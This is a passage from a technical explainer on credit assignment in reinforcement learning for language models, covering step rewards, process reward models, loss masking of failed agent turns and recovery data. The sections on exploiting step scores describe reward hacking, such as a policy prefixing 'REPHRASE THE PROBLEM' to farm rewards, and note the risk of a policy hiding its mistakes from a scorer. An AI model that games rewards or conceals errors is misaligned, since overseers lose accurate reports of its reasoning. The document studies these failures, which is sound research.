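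An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model, called the critic, to predict the final reward from each point in the attempt. Let Vₜ be the prediction before step t and rₜ the reward for that step. Ignoring discounting, the weights are

δₜ = rₜ + Vₜ₊₁ − Vₜ and Aₜ = δₜ + λAₜ₊₁

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far later surprises travel back. The table applies this to the failed fraction solution, with a critic that predicts the true values: 0.8 before steps 1 and 2, 0.9 before steps 3 and 4, and 0.1 before step 5.

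| Step | GRPO | PPO, λ = 1 | PPO, λ = 0.5 | PPO, λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Denominator is 3x − 7 | −2 | −0.8 | −0.06 | 0 |
| 2. x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 | −2 | −0.8 | −0.11 | +0.1 |
| 3. 5x = 2(3x − 7) | −2 | −0.9 | −0.43 | 0 |
| 4. 5x = 6x − 7 | −2 | −0.9 | −0.85 | −0.8 |
| 5. x = 7 | −2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

With λ = 0, an accurate critic credits each step with exactly its advantage, without any step labels, even though the only reward comes at the end. But the critic takes up as much memory as another large model, and with a low λ its errors directly affect the weight updates. GRPO avoids both problems by not using a critic.

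### Rewarding progress

A trainer can also give a reward at the end of each step. If step k scores sₖ and the final check gives R, the total reward for the attempt is R + Σ sₖ. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) put the gain from earlier methods that used step scores of this kind at only 1 to 2% over final rewards. Setlur also led the 2024 study of step-level pairs described in the previous section.

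In the new method, a step's score is its advantage, which the researchers call its progress. Rollouts from a separate policy, called the prover, supply the estimates. A model that learns to predict these advantages is a process advantage verifier. The weight on a step is then

w = Q + αA

where Q is the chance that the policy in training will succeed after the step, A is the step's progress under the prover, and α sets the strength of the step scores. During training, the actual result of the attempt stands in for Q, and the trainer subtracts a baseline to reduce noise.

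If the prover's chances match the values in the fraction example and α is 5, adding five times each step's progress to the λ = 1 column gives −0.8, −0.3, −0.9, −4.9 and −0.6. The slip now gets more than five times as much blame as any of the correct steps before it. A step in a failed attempt can also get a positive weight if it makes enough progress.

Setlur and colleagues show that if the prover is the policy itself, the step scores don't change the direction of the average update. A prover that nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds is no use either, because no step changes its chances much. To build provers of different strengths, they vary K, the number of continuations in the keep-the-best policy from the 2024 study. With K = 32, the chance of success after the slip in step 4 rises from 0.1 to 0.97, so the slip looks almost harmless. But with K = 4, a good step on a hard problem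 that raises the policy's chance from 2% to 10% raises the prover's from 8% to 34%, so the step stands out more clearly.

### What the sixfold gain counts

Setlur and colleagues tested the method on Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They fine-tuned both on MATH and then on correct solutions the models had written. Reinforcement learning ran for 10,000 iterations on the smaller model and 5,000 on the larger. With step scores, the smaller model solved about 26% of 500 MATH test problems and the larger about 56%, each six or seven points more than the same model trained on final rewards alone. Step scores also let the smaller model match the accuracy of final-reward training in a sixth of the iterations, and the larger model in a fifth.

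The sixfold figure refers only to iterations of reinforcement learning. It excludes the computation needed to build the verifier, a 9-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on more than 300,000 partial solutions for each policy. The researchers report estimating the chance of success from each partial solution with 20 rollouts, which implies about six million rollouts. The 10,000-iteration reinforcement learning run used 320,000 attempts, if each iteration used 32. For the reinforcement learning itself, they calculate that the smaller model needed 2.5 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations with step scores and about 2.4 times as many, 5.9 × 10¹⁸, without them. They argue that trainers can spread the computation used to build the verifier over later uses.

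The experiment shows that doing more computation before reinforcement learning can reduce the number of iterations needed during it. It does not measure the value of human step labels, because all of the verifier's training data came from checking final answers. Setlur and colleagues also found that the 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both policies. A weaker model can apparently help train a stronger one, as long as the weaker model's chances of success depend on the stronger model's steps.

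### How a policy exploits step scores

When a trainer adds up ordinary step scores, a policy can get a higher total reward by writing more steps. For example, the five-step correct solution to the fraction problem earlier got step probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93 and 0.96 from a process reward model. A wrong solution has twelve steps, of which eleven score 0.90 and the one with the slip scores 0.20. The table shows each solution's final reward (1 for the right solution, 0 for the wrong one) plus its step scores under four rules. The last rule uses the chance of success, which starts at 0.8 for both solutions, instead of the probability that a step is right.

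| Rule for the step scores | Short right solution | Long wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 5.79 | 10.10 |
| Average | 1.96 | 0.84 |
| Minimum | 1.93 | 0.20 |
| Total change in the chance of success | 1.20 | −0.80 |

When the step scores are summed, the wrong solution gets nearly twice as much reward as the right one. A right answer adds about as much reward as one extra step, so the policy can make up for a wrong answer by restating the problem once or twice. Averaging the step scores removes the direct reward for length, but easy filler steps can still reduce the effect of a bad score.

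Setlur and colleagues saw this kind of failure when they used the chance of success itself as the step score. Test accuracy soon dropped while the training reward kept rising. In one version, the score was a prover's chance of success, and the policy learned to begin every solution with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". A capable prover is still likely to succeed after a restatement, so the policy earned a reward for writing one. When asked how many four-person committees a club of 25 can form, the policy set up the right formula but answered 104,005 instead of 12,650.

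A fluent but wrong solution can also get a high score. In *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) describe a problem where the task is to find the largest possible value of (wx + xy + yz)/(w² + x² + y² + z²) for positive numbers. The answer is (1 + √5)/4, or about 0.81. Their model assumed that all four numbers were equal and got 3/4. The steps after that assumption were orderly and consistent, and the attempt scored 0.736 out of 1.

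### Taking the lowest score

If an attempt's step reward is its lowest step score, extra steps cannot raise it. The long wrong solution gets 0.20 no matter how many sound steps surround the mistake. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) reported that training collapsed almost immediately with summed scores but stayed stable with a rule based on the minimum.

Rewarding the minimum step score still puts long correct solutions at a disadvantage, as it does when choosing among finished solutions. It also discourages checking, because a policy that corrects its mistake earns no more step reward than one that continues without correcting it. The minimum also fails when no single step looks bad, as may happen in the example where the model sets all four variables equal.

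### Rewarding changes in value

When the reward is progress, the step scores add up to V(whole attempt) − V(problem alone), as the advantages did in the fraction example. A restatement gets about 0 because it barely changes the chance of success. Padding doesn't help either. In the fraction example, the problem alone has a value of 0.8, so the total reward is at most 0.2 for any number of steps, even if the ending of a wrong solution is scored as right.

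Setlur and colleagues connect this to a 1999 result by Ng and colleagues, which shows that rewards of this form do not change which policy is best. When the estimates are exact, V(whole attempt) equals the final reward R, so the step rewards add up to R minus a constant. Their sum ranks whole attempts exactly as the final check does, but the policy receives credit earlier. The result does not guarantee that training will find the best policy, and a learned verifier will make errors that a policy may exploit.

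### Centring the scores of wrong attempts

Rezaei Ravari and colleagues use an ordinary process reward model but limit the reward it gives wrong attempts. Like GRPO, their method, PROGRS, samples a group of attempts at each problem and calculates the usual weight from the final results. It then adds a step-based score for each attempt. For wrong attempts, it first subtracts the average score of all the wrong attempts in the group. In the example above, that average was 0.643, so the fluent wrong solution's added score was 0.736 − 0.643 = 0.093 instead of 0.736.

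Right attempts keep their full scores, because centring them too would narrow the gap between right and wrong attempts, and in early experiments it lowered accuracy. The scores matter most when every attempt in a group is wrong, because GRPO learns nothing from such a group, while PROGRS still favours the attempts with better steps.

Rezaei Ravari and colleagues argue that centring only reduces noise and leaves the average update unchanged. Their proof relies on ∇ log π averaging to zero over a policy's attempts, which is true of all attempts together but not of the wrong ones alone. Giving every wrong attempt the same bonus makes wrong answers more likely, so removing the bonus changes the direction of training. This is probably the main reason centring helps.

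The experiments compared PROGRS with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that uses only final rewards, by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the hardest MATH problems. With eight attempts per problem, PROGRS scored 74.9% on 500 MATH test problems and DAPO scored 68.4%. DAPO scored 69.7% with sixteen attempts. Without centring the step scores, PROGRS scored 67.8%, which was worse than using no step scores. Removing centring also made answers to problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, about 10% longer and lowered accuracy on them from 10.7% to 8.3%.

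The gains were less consistent with a 7-billion-parameter policy. With PROGRS, it scored 81.5% on MATH but only 57.0% on AMC competition problems, where one outcome-only baseline scored 66.0%. The counts of attempts also leave out the computation needed to run the process reward model on every solution. Unlike Setlur and colleagues' verifier, that model was trained on a language-model judge's verdicts on individual steps as well as on rollouts, so PROGRS uses step information that final-answer checks do not contain.

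### Why developers trained 2025's reasoning models on outcomes

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model trained with GRPO on tasks with checkable results. An experimental version, R1-Zero, was trained without prior supervised fine-tuning and was rewarded only for correct results and properly formatted responses. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from about 16% to more than 70% during training. Yao and colleagues credit R1 with making this approach the new standard.

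DeepSeek had also tried process reward models and listed them among its unsuccessful attempts. It reported three problems. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Intermediate steps are also hard to check, since labels from models were unreliable and labels from people did not scale. Policies exploit a learned scorer, so the trainer has to keep retraining it. DeepSeek concluded that process reward models were good at ranking finished solutions, but that their benefits in large-scale reinforcement learning were small compared with the extra computation.

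Those reasons were sound for the tasks DeepSeek was considering. A program can check a mathematics answer with very little computation, and fluent writing does not affect the result. A developer with enough computing power can sample more attempts, which weakens the case for a method whose main benefit is needing fewer. Earlier results with step scores had also been modest.

Developers have since moved to tasks where a final check is unavailable or gives too little information. A proof has no final answer to compare with a key. For DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, DeepSeek trained a verifier to read a whole proof and grade it 0, 0.5 or 1, and used the grade as a reward. The verifier examines the reasoning, but the policy still gets one grade per proof instead of a score for each step. Agent runs can end in a simple check, but that check gives only one result for dozens of turns.

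The evidence for step scores still comes from models much smaller than R1. Setlur and colleagues and Rezaei Ravari and colleagues used policies with at most 9 billion parameters, so their studies do not test DeepSeek's conclusion about large-scale training.

### Step credit for agents without step labels

Several 2026 methods give agents step-level credit using only the final reward, and they differ in how they divide that reward among the steps. Three common tests are ALFWorld (household chores simulated in text), WebShop (a simulated online shop) and ScienceWorld (simulated science experiments).

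*AttnSR* (2026) divides the reward according to the policy's attention, the internal weights that show how much each token draws on earlier ones. The method starts from the last turn and traces attention back through the run to estimate how much the ending depended on each earlier turn. The earlier turns then share a budget of

0.25 × C × (R − average recent reward)

where C, between 0 and 1, is lower when the attention pattern is weak or inconsistent. The final turn still gets the ordinary reward. Suppose recent runs average 0.9 and C is 0.8. A successful run then has 0.02 to share among its earlier turns, and a failed run has −0.18. The budget never exceeds 0.25, so a policy cannot collect more by taking extra turns. But every earlier turn in a failed run gets a penalty, and a useful turn gets a larger one if the later turns relied on it.

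GRAFT, a method by Yao and colleagues, merges identical situations from a group of runs into a graph and estimates the value of each from the results of the runs that passed through it. Suppose four agents must heat an apple. Two open the fridge, and one of them succeeds. The other two open a drawer and fail. The value is 1/4 at the start, 1/2 at the fridge and 0 at the drawer. Opening the fridge therefore gets +0.25, even in the run that later fails, and opening the drawer gets −0.25. GRPO would give every action in all three failed runs the same penalty.

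*Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a critic but passes credit back turn by turn. Ordinary PPO multiplies credit by λ at every token, so with λ = 0.95 almost none would survive a single turn of 200 tokens. If credit is instead multiplied by 0.8 at each turn, about a tenth of it still reaches a decision ten turns earlier. A second calculation divides each turn's credit among its tokens without changing the turn's average. In one search agent's runs, typically 89.5% of the variation in the critic's predictions within a run was between turns, which supports treating a turn as the natural unit.

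The table gives success rates in percent for each method and for an algorithm that used only the final reward in the usual way.

| Study | Policy | Benchmark | Final reward only | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AttnSR* | Qwen2.5-7B | ALFWorld | 91.2 (PPO) | 97.1 |
| *AttnSR* | Qwen2.5-7B | ScienceWorld | 28.6 (PPO) | 30.9 |
| *AttnSR* | Qwen2.5-7B | WebShop | 40.2 (PPO) | 41.0 |
| Yao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | ALFWorld | 72.8 (GRPO) | 97.4 |
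| Yao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | WebShop | 56.8 (GRPO) | 82.3 |
| Ren and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 39.3 (GRPO) | 48.1 |
| Ren and colleagues | Qwen3-30B | BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 41.8 (GRPO) | 50.3 |

For AttnSR, only the ALFWorld gain remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Each result comes from a single training run, so the test does not account for random variation between runs. On ALFWorld, a control that simply gave later turns a larger share reached 92.3%, which suggests the choice of turns matters.

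GRAFT has the largest gains, but they don't come from the graph alone. The method also rescales the credit among actions taken from the same situation. When an action has no others to compare with, the rescaling keeps only the sign of its advantage, so a tiny advantage counts as much as a large one. Removing the rescaling from a simplified version of GRAFT lowered ALFWorld success from 96.1% to 71.3%, about the level of GRPO. GRAFT also relies on runs reaching the same situation again, as they often do in a simulated kitchen. On questions that required text search, it averaged 48.6% with a 7-billion-parameter policy, only 1.4 points above an earlier method that also compares runs in matching situations.

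Ren and colleagues chose the best checkpoint from each training run, which probably inflates all their scores a little. In their ablation, passing credit back by turn raised the smaller model's score only from PPO's 40.9% to 41.8%, and then dividing that credit among the tokens within each turn raised it to 48.1%.

GRAFT and the multiscale method both estimate advantages under the policy itself. Setlur and colleagues showed that using such advantages would not change the direction of the average update. But training uses only a few runs per task, so each update can be far from the average. Assigning credit more accurately within those runs makes updates less noisy, and noise is a serious problem when a single result determines the credit for dozens of turns.

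### When step rewards and final rewards conflict

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *RSPO* that step rewards can steer an agent away from the actual goal. They trained a model to predict a reward for each step so that the rewards in a run would add up to its final result. They then trained a WebShop agent on these predicted rewards alone. The agent's success rate rose and then fell, while the predicted rewards kept climbing.

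Their solution uses step rewards only to find new behaviour. In each cycle, a copy of the agent trains on step rewards for three updates and then collects runs. The trainer replaces the step rewards in those runs with the final results. The original agent then trains for three updates on final rewards only, with seven-eighths of its data coming from its own runs and one-eighth from the copy's most successful runs. The step rewards therefore affect the original agent only through the copy's runs, which can include ways of succeeding that it would not have tried.

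With a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, this raised GRPO's success rate from 69.0% to 74.7% on ALFWorld and from 65.1% to 70.6% on WebShop. The 5.7-point gain on ALFWorld is smaller than the 7.1-point standard deviation across GRPO's three training runs. The comparison also doesn't account for the extra training of the copy, which takes as many updates as the agent's. An ablation on WebShop does support the main idea. When the copy trained on final rewards instead of step rewards, success was 64.1%, no better than plain GRPO.

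These gains depend heavily on the baseline. With the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on WebShop, GRPO scored 56.8% in results that Yao and colleagues took from earlier papers and 65.1% in runs by Liu and colleagues. With the 7-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, PPO scored between 80.4% and 91.2% in different studies. Some of these differences are larger than the new methods' reported gains, so the results cannot show which way of dividing the final reward works best.

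## Choosing which parts of a failed run to train on

Supervised fine-tuning can make a turn more likely, but its loss has no term that makes one less likely. The trainer can therefore use a negative label only to decide what to leave out, whereas preference training and reinforcement learning can use it to penalize a turn. An outcome label covers the whole run, so the trainer has to keep or drop all of it, while step labels let the trainer keep some turns and leave out others.

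### One run, four treatments

Suppose a coding agent has ten turns to fix a program that prints the wrong delivery date. It does the following:

1. Lists the files.
2. Runs the tests and sees one fail.
3. Opens the file that calculates the date.
4. Edits a different file, which only formats the date.
5. Extends that edit.
6. Runs the tests again and sees the same one fail.
7. Undoes both edits and corrects the calculation.
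8. Runs the tests, which all pass.
9. Runs them again without having changed anything.
10. Writes a summary and runs out of turns before submitting.

The error is at turn 4 and the repair at turn 7. The run counts as a failure, although the agent fixed the bug.

| Treatment | Turns the policy trains on | Label needed |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the run | none | outcome |
| Keep everything | 1 to 10 | none |
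| Cut at the error | 1 to 3 | first error |
| Keep the error in the context, with no training loss on it | 1 to 3 and 6 to 10 | a verdict on every turn |

Discarding the run loses eight reasonable turns, including the repair. Keeping all of it teaches the policy to edit the wrong file. Cutting the run at the error is safe but leaves no repair to train on. *STeCa* (2025) describes a variant that adds a repair after the wrong action. A language model writes a thought that points out the mistake and leads to the correct action, which the trainer must already know.

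The last treatment is called loss masking. The trainer gives each turn a mask mₜ, which is 0 for a wrong turn and 1 for any other, and minimises

L = −Σ mₜ log π(aₜ | the task and everything before turn t)

Turns 4 and 5 add nothing to the loss, but they stay in the policy's context for turn 7. If the trainer deleted them, turn 7 would undo edits that don't appear in the context. Agent trainers already mask tool output this way, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains, because the policy did not write it. Masking wrong turns extends the same mechanism to text that the policy did write.

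### The same runs with and without a mask

Three papers each trained a model on the same runs with and without masking the wrong parts. *RS-Claw-Evolution* (Ouyang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) trained small agents to analyse satellite data. *WebSTAR* (He, Chawla and colleagues, 2025) trained agents to operate web pages by clicking and typing. *ROSS* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) retrained a model on successful attempts it had written earlier in training. The table shows success rates or test scores in percent.

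| Study | Test | Before training | Loss on every turn | Wrong parts masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues, 4B model | Satellite data | 31.8 | 37.5 | 41.5 |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 8B model | Satellite data | 19.3 | 44.9 | 46.6 |
| *ROSS*, 35B model | Six tests of mathematics, coding and instruction following | 58.4 | 58.5 | 62.2 |
| He and colleagues, 7B model | Ten websites | not reported | 29.9 | 39.6 |

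Masking helped every time, by 1.7 to 9.7 points. The gain was largest for web agents, whose training data contained the most errors. He et al. collected runs from an OpenAI computer-use agent and kept the 13,338 that GPT-4o judged successful. o4-mini then scored each step from 0 to 10, and fewer than half scored above 5. With masking, the model therefore learned from 46,000 steps instead of 97,000.

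The step grader agreed with the researchers' hand labels on 73% of 100 steps, a kappa of about 0.46. It rejected 16 of the 52 steps that the researchers accepted, mostly exploratory steps that were not wrong. Masking still worked well with these imperfect labels. When the researchers varied the cut-off while keeping the number of training steps the same, a lenient cut-off of 2 gave 29.7% success, and cut-offs from 4 to 8 gave between 40.2% and 43.3%.

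Ouyang and colleagues mask a turn when the software returns an error message or the agent breaks a rule of the task, so they need no grader. The test had only 176 tasks, and the mask's gain was seven tasks for the smaller model and three for the larger. The share of turns that triggered an error is clearer evidence. With the mask, it fell from 36.9% to 31.6% for the smaller model and from 23.7% to 18.0% for the larger.

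This kind of rule misses mistakes that produce no error message. In the invented run, the wrong edit at turn 4 produces no error, so the policy would train on it. The rule could also mask turns 2 and 6, where running the tests was the right thing to do, because a failing test prints an error.

In *ROSS*, the language model GLM-5.2 read each successful attempt and marked the passages worth imitating. Training on every successful attempt lowered the average score slightly, to 57.7. Dropping the attempts that GLM-5.2 rejected raised it to 58.5, and also masking the bad passages in the rest raised it to 62.2. In a separate experiment on mathematics alone, masking added only 0.7 points.

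In mathematics, the reviewer's main reason for masking text was a mistake that the model later visibly corrected, which was the case in about 70% of the attempts that the team sampled. In coding, the main reason was redundant exploration. Masking was still needed as the original policy improved. Over the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the masked share of the text fell from 11.6% to 9.3% in mathematics but rose from 22.7% to 28.1% in coding.

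All three comparisons used only runs that had succeeded. Their masks removed bad steps that an outcome label would have marked as good, like the spurious steps in successful solutions discussed under preference training. These results support masking, but they don't show that training on the good turns of a failed run is useful.

### Masks that no comparison isolates

Qian, Li and colleagues (2026) used masks in *AREX-2* to teach an agent to keep improving its work over many rounds. They had a stronger agent work for hours on machine-learning and programming tasks, receiving a score after every submission. They kept a run if its best submission scored high enough and the agent had followed the rules, and they set no condition on individual rounds. They argue that removing every setback would leave the model with nothing to learn from when a round fails.

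Their mask covers steps that are correct but useless as well as errors, so in the invented run it would cover turn 9 along with turns 4 and 5. The loss applies only to steps that move the work forward, such as diagnosing a failure, repairing it or changing strategy.

After training, the 27-billion-parameter model won medals in 81.8% of attempts at a set of machine-learning competitions, up from 68.2% before training with the same number of rounds and written guidance. Qian and colleagues varied the guidance, the rounds and the training, but not the mask, so the 13.6-point gain could come mostly from training on long runs rather than from the mask.

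*Agentic-R1* (Du, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) built its recovery examples from two teachers, one that solved mathematics problems by writing and running code and one that reasoned in text. When one teacher failed and the other succeeded, the researchers joined the two attempts with a fixed sentence such as "Wait, the code is not correct, let's try text reasoning." About half of the 2,678 training examples were built this way. The loss mask excluded the whole failed attempt, any code that raised an error, and the output from running code.

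This is masking with one outcome label for each half, so every step of the failed attempt gets the same treatment. Some of those attempts may have been sound, because a teacher also failed if it exceeded a randomly chosen length limit. The second teacher never saw the first attempt, so its solution starts over without identifying the mistake. The student probably learns more about when to switch methods than about how to locate an error.

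On 87 problems with large numerical answers, the student trained on joined solutions scored 59.3%, compared with 40.0% for one trained on separate solutions. This supports joining the solutions, but the effect of masking the failed halves is unknown because Du and colleagues do not report a version that trains on them.

### Failed runs that beat another teacher's successes

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, tested whether failed runs are useful even without masks. They trained two sizes of Qwen3 model on runs from different teachers and evaluated them on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks.

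| Training runs | 8B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| 8,100 successful runs by Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.6% | 15.4% |
| 2,500 failed runs by DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.5% | 16.1% |
| 8,100 successful runs by DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.5% | 20.6% |

The 32B model scored 0.7 points higher after training on 2,500 failed runs than after training on more than three times as many successful runs from Claude. That difference is too small to establish that the failures were better, and the 8B model did better with the successful runs. It is still surprising that so few failed runs came close to matching the successful ones.

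The comparison varies the teacher as well as whether the run succeeded. Of the four teachers, Claude was the best at the tasks but produced the weakest students. Yang, Tao and colleagues attribute this to how often each teacher inspected a file or folder before acting on it, such as by reading a script before running it. The share of actions that followed such an inspection was 2.5% in Claude's successful runs, 13.4% in DeepSeek's successful runs and 14.1% in DeepSeek's failed ones. Claude also finished in 3.8 turns on average, compared with 7.3 for DeepSeek, so each of its runs gave the students fewer turns to learn from.

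When DeepSeek was the teacher for both, training on successful runs did better than training on failed ones by 4.5 points for the 32B model and 7.0 points for the 8B model. This comparison is also confounded, because there were three times as many successful runs. An experiment with equal numbers of failed and successful runs from the same teacher on the same tasks would show how useful a failed run is for training. Masking the incorrect turns as well would show how much of the remaining gap comes from imitating mistakes.

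The same researchers showed that masking useful turns can hurt a model. When they masked the turns in DeepSeek's successful runs where the agent inspected its surroundings, the 32B model's score fell from 20.6% to 13.8%, although the inspections stayed in the context. In a milder test, they masked fewer than one turn per run on average. Masking inspections that supported a later action lowered the score to 17.2%, while masking the same number of random turns lowered it to 19.1%.

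A grader that is harsh on exploration, like the one He and colleagues used, might treat turns 1 to 3 of the invented run as making no progress because they change nothing in the program. But those turns would teach a policy to inspect the program before editing it. People often disagree about which step of a run is at fault, so a mask that covers only clear errors is probably safer.

### Do examples of recovery teach recovery?

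An agent trained only on clean successes has no training examples of what follows a mistake, so turn 5 of the invented run would be unfamiliar to it. Ouyang and colleagues tested this by training on 1,200 error-free expert runs, the same number as in their other conditions. The 8B model reached 35.2%, compared with 44.9% after unmasked training on runs that contained errors and recoveries. Training on the clean runs also raised the share of the model's turns that triggered an error from 53.1% to 57.8%.

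The larger model therefore gained 17 tasks from including recoveries and only three more from masking the errors. Part of the first gain may come from more varied training data. All the runs covered the same 12 training tasks, and expert runs with no false starts are probably more alike than runs in which a teacher model worked out its own solution.

Yang, Tao and colleagues found less benefit from recoveries. When they kept only runs with no error messages, 1,700 runs from DeepSeek trained the 32B model to 19.1%, close to the 20.6% from the full 8,100. They also compared training on the longest and the shortest successful runs for the same tasks. The longest runs averaged 3.8 turns with errors and the shortest 2.7, but the student trained on the longest runs scored lower, at 12.7% against 13.9%. They trained on these runs without masks, so the extra mistakes may have cancelled out the value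 of the extra repairs.

The two sets of results are compatible if the useful steps in a run are those that check the surroundings. DeepSeek's error-free runs still contain many such checks, whereas an expert run that follows a known correct path may need few. Neither study measured this directly.

Adding more recovery data can also hurt performance. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained agents that operate desktop software. They used two critic models to remove incorrect steps from both successful and failed runs, so they kept the usable parts of failures. They varied the share of training examples in which the agent reflects on a mistake, keeping the total at 100,000 examples. Success on a set of desktop tasks was highest, at 21.4%, when reflections made up 10% of the data. At 30%, it fell to 14.8%, lower than with no reflections. They suggest that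 too many reflections lead to ineffective ones, and some of their agents failed because they reflected too much and ran out of turns.

The source of the mistakes mattered too. In a separate comparison, adding human demonstrators' reflections on their own mistakes raised the success rate only from 15.3% to 16.1%. Using reflections on agents' mistakes instead raised it to 18.8%. People tend to make mistakes that are visible immediately, such as a wrong click, while an agent's wrong plan may take several steps to show.

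Training on reflective examples may improve a model's written reasoning without teaching it to correct itself. *First Try Matters* (2025) reports that reflections in reasoning models mostly confirm the first answer instead of correcting it. Fine-tuning on data with many reflections raised accuracy by making the first attempt right more often. A higher score after training on recoveries is therefore weak evidence that the model recovers from errors better.

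Bu and colleagues offer a more direct measure with a benchmark that places an agent in the middle of a run, a set number of steps after a mistake, and records whether it completes the task. Their 32-billion-parameter model succeeded in 41.8% of cases when started one step after the mistake and 33.2% when started five steps after. OpenCUA-32B, another open agent of the same size, fell from 37.2% to 25.9%.

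### Labels for steps that a later step corrects

Masking leaves a wrong step unrewarded, but reward models and reinforcement learning can penalize it, which raises the problem of how to label self-correction. First-error labels don't cover the repair at turn 7, while Yang and colleagues' labels in *Beyond the First Error* would mark it correct.

Labels computed from rollouts have the opposite bias, since a mistake looks harmless if the policy usually fixes it. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) corrects for this by having a language model check whether a later step in each successful rollout explicitly revises the step in question. If so, that rollout counts as a failure for that step only. Suppose six of eight rollouts from turn 4 succeed, but five of those six first undo turn 4's edit. The estimate for turn 4 then falls from 6/8 to 1/8, while the turns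 that undid the edit keep their credit.

A trainer can also reward the correction itself. The reward scheme in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) first checks whether a reflection judges the previous step correctly. A reflection fails this check if it invents an error in a sound step or approves a wrong one. Further credit depends on proposing a valid fix and locating the error exactly. The order matters because a policy rewarded simply for reflecting could learn to doubt correct work.

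### Whether penalties discourage self-correction

Suppose a trainer gives 1 for a successful run and subtracts 1 for the first wrong step. A run with no errors scores 1, one that errs but recovers and succeeds scores 0, and one that errs and fails scores −1. Giving up immediately also scores 0, so on a hard task where the first attempt is usually wrong, giving up usually scores at least as well as trying. The policy may also learn to hide its mistakes. If the scorer detects them mainly when the policy's output mentions them, fixing them without comment scores higher and makes the reasoning harder to check.

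In an ablation relevant to the first of these risks, Ouyang and colleagues trained the fine-tuned 4B model with GRPO, which gives every turn in a run the same weight. A successful run earned 10 points, minus 0.1 for each turn and 0.25 for each error. A ten-turn success with one error earns 8.75, and a six-turn success with no errors earns 9.4. If a group contains only these two kinds of run, the ten-turn run scores below the average, so every turn in it gets a negative weight, including the one that repaired the error.

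Their remedy changes the weights of successful runs. When the run is below average, the turns after its last error get a weight of 0 instead of a negative weight. When the run is above average, the turns that caused errors get 0 instead of a positive weight. Accuracy was 65.9% with these changes and 63.1% without them, a difference of five tasks. The share of turns with errors was 6.1% with them and 7.7% without.

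Much of the full version's gain could come from withholding credit from mistakes rather than from protecting repairs. The researchers also tested a plain success-or-failure reward, under which a successful run can never fall below its group's average. Only the rule about error turns could have any effect in that version, and it still raised accuracy from 58.5% to 61.9%.

The penalties did not make the agent's runs unusually short. Runs averaged 13.1 turns with penalties and no protection, compared with 11.7 under the plain success-or-failure reward. But the reward with penalties also gave failed runs partial credit for progress, which could have encouraged longer runs. The researchers did not count how often the agent corrected itself, so the experiment cannot show whether penalties made it do so less often.

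Few benchmarks could show whether penalising the first wrong step affects a model's ability to recover from mistakes. *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that work through a command line, finds that most evaluations emphasise final outcomes and reveal recovery only unevenly. A direct test would train the same policy with and without the penalty, start both versions from a point after a mistake, and compare how often each notices the mistake, admits it and finishes the task.

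## How many labelled attempts each kind of label requires

The experiments so far compare step labels with outcome labels on particular models and problem sets. Mathematical results can show how the number of labelled attempts needed grows as a task gets longer. That growth can be slow or very fast, and both cases occur in a small puzzle.

### Twenty two-way choices

Suppose a task consists of 20 junctions in a row, each with one correct turn and one incorrect turn. Knowing the correct turn at one junction doesn't help at the others, and an attempt succeeds only if all 20 choices are correct. The learner doesn't know any of the correct turns at the start, so it chooses at random and then receives a label.

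With pass/fail labels, a random attempt succeeds with probability (1/2)²⁰, or one in 1,048,576. The learner needs 2²⁰ attempts on average to succeed once, and from that success it learns all 20 correct choices. A learner that never repeats a failed pattern still needs about 524,000 attempts on average.

If the label instead gives the number of right choices, the learner can make one attempt, note the count, and then change one choice at a time. The count rises if the new choice is right and falls if the old one was. After 19 changes the learner knows 19 choices, and the original count settles the last one, so the learner needs only 20 attempts. Random attempts do about as well, because each count gives one linear equation in 20 unknowns, and 20 random equations almost always have a single solution.

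A label on every step needs only one attempt, since a choice marked wrong reveals that the other turning is right.

A first-error label at junction k shows the correct choices at junctions 1 to k but nothing about later ones. To learn anything about junction 20, the learner needs an attempt with the first 19 choices right, which happens on average once in 2¹⁹ (524,288) random attempts. If attempts stay random, first-error labels therefore only halve the number of attempts needed.

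Step-level labels greatly reduce the number of attempts needed if each new attempt keeps the choices already settled and guesses only the rest. Each failure then comes from one wrong guess at a junction the learner had not yet settled. With two options at each of the 20 junctions, the learner guesses wrong at half of them on average, so it fails about 10 times before it succeeds. Counting information gives the same figure, because settling the 20 choices takes 20 bits and each label provides about 2. A label provides that much because the first error falls at the first unsettled junction half the time, at the next one a quarter of the time, and so on.

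| Label on each attempt | Average attempts, always choosing at random | Average attempts, reusing what earlier labels settled |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 1,048,576 | about 524,000 |
| First error | 524,288 | about 10 |
| Number of right choices | about 20 | 20 |
| Verdict on every step | 1 | 1 |

A trained language model starts out better than random guessing at each step. The more accurate its steps are, the less it loses by having only pass/fail labels for whole attempts.

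| Chance of getting each of 20 choices right | Attempts per success |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1,048,576 |
| 70% | 1,253 |
| 80% | 87 |
| 90% | 8 |
| 95% | 3 |

### When the result is a sum of step rewards

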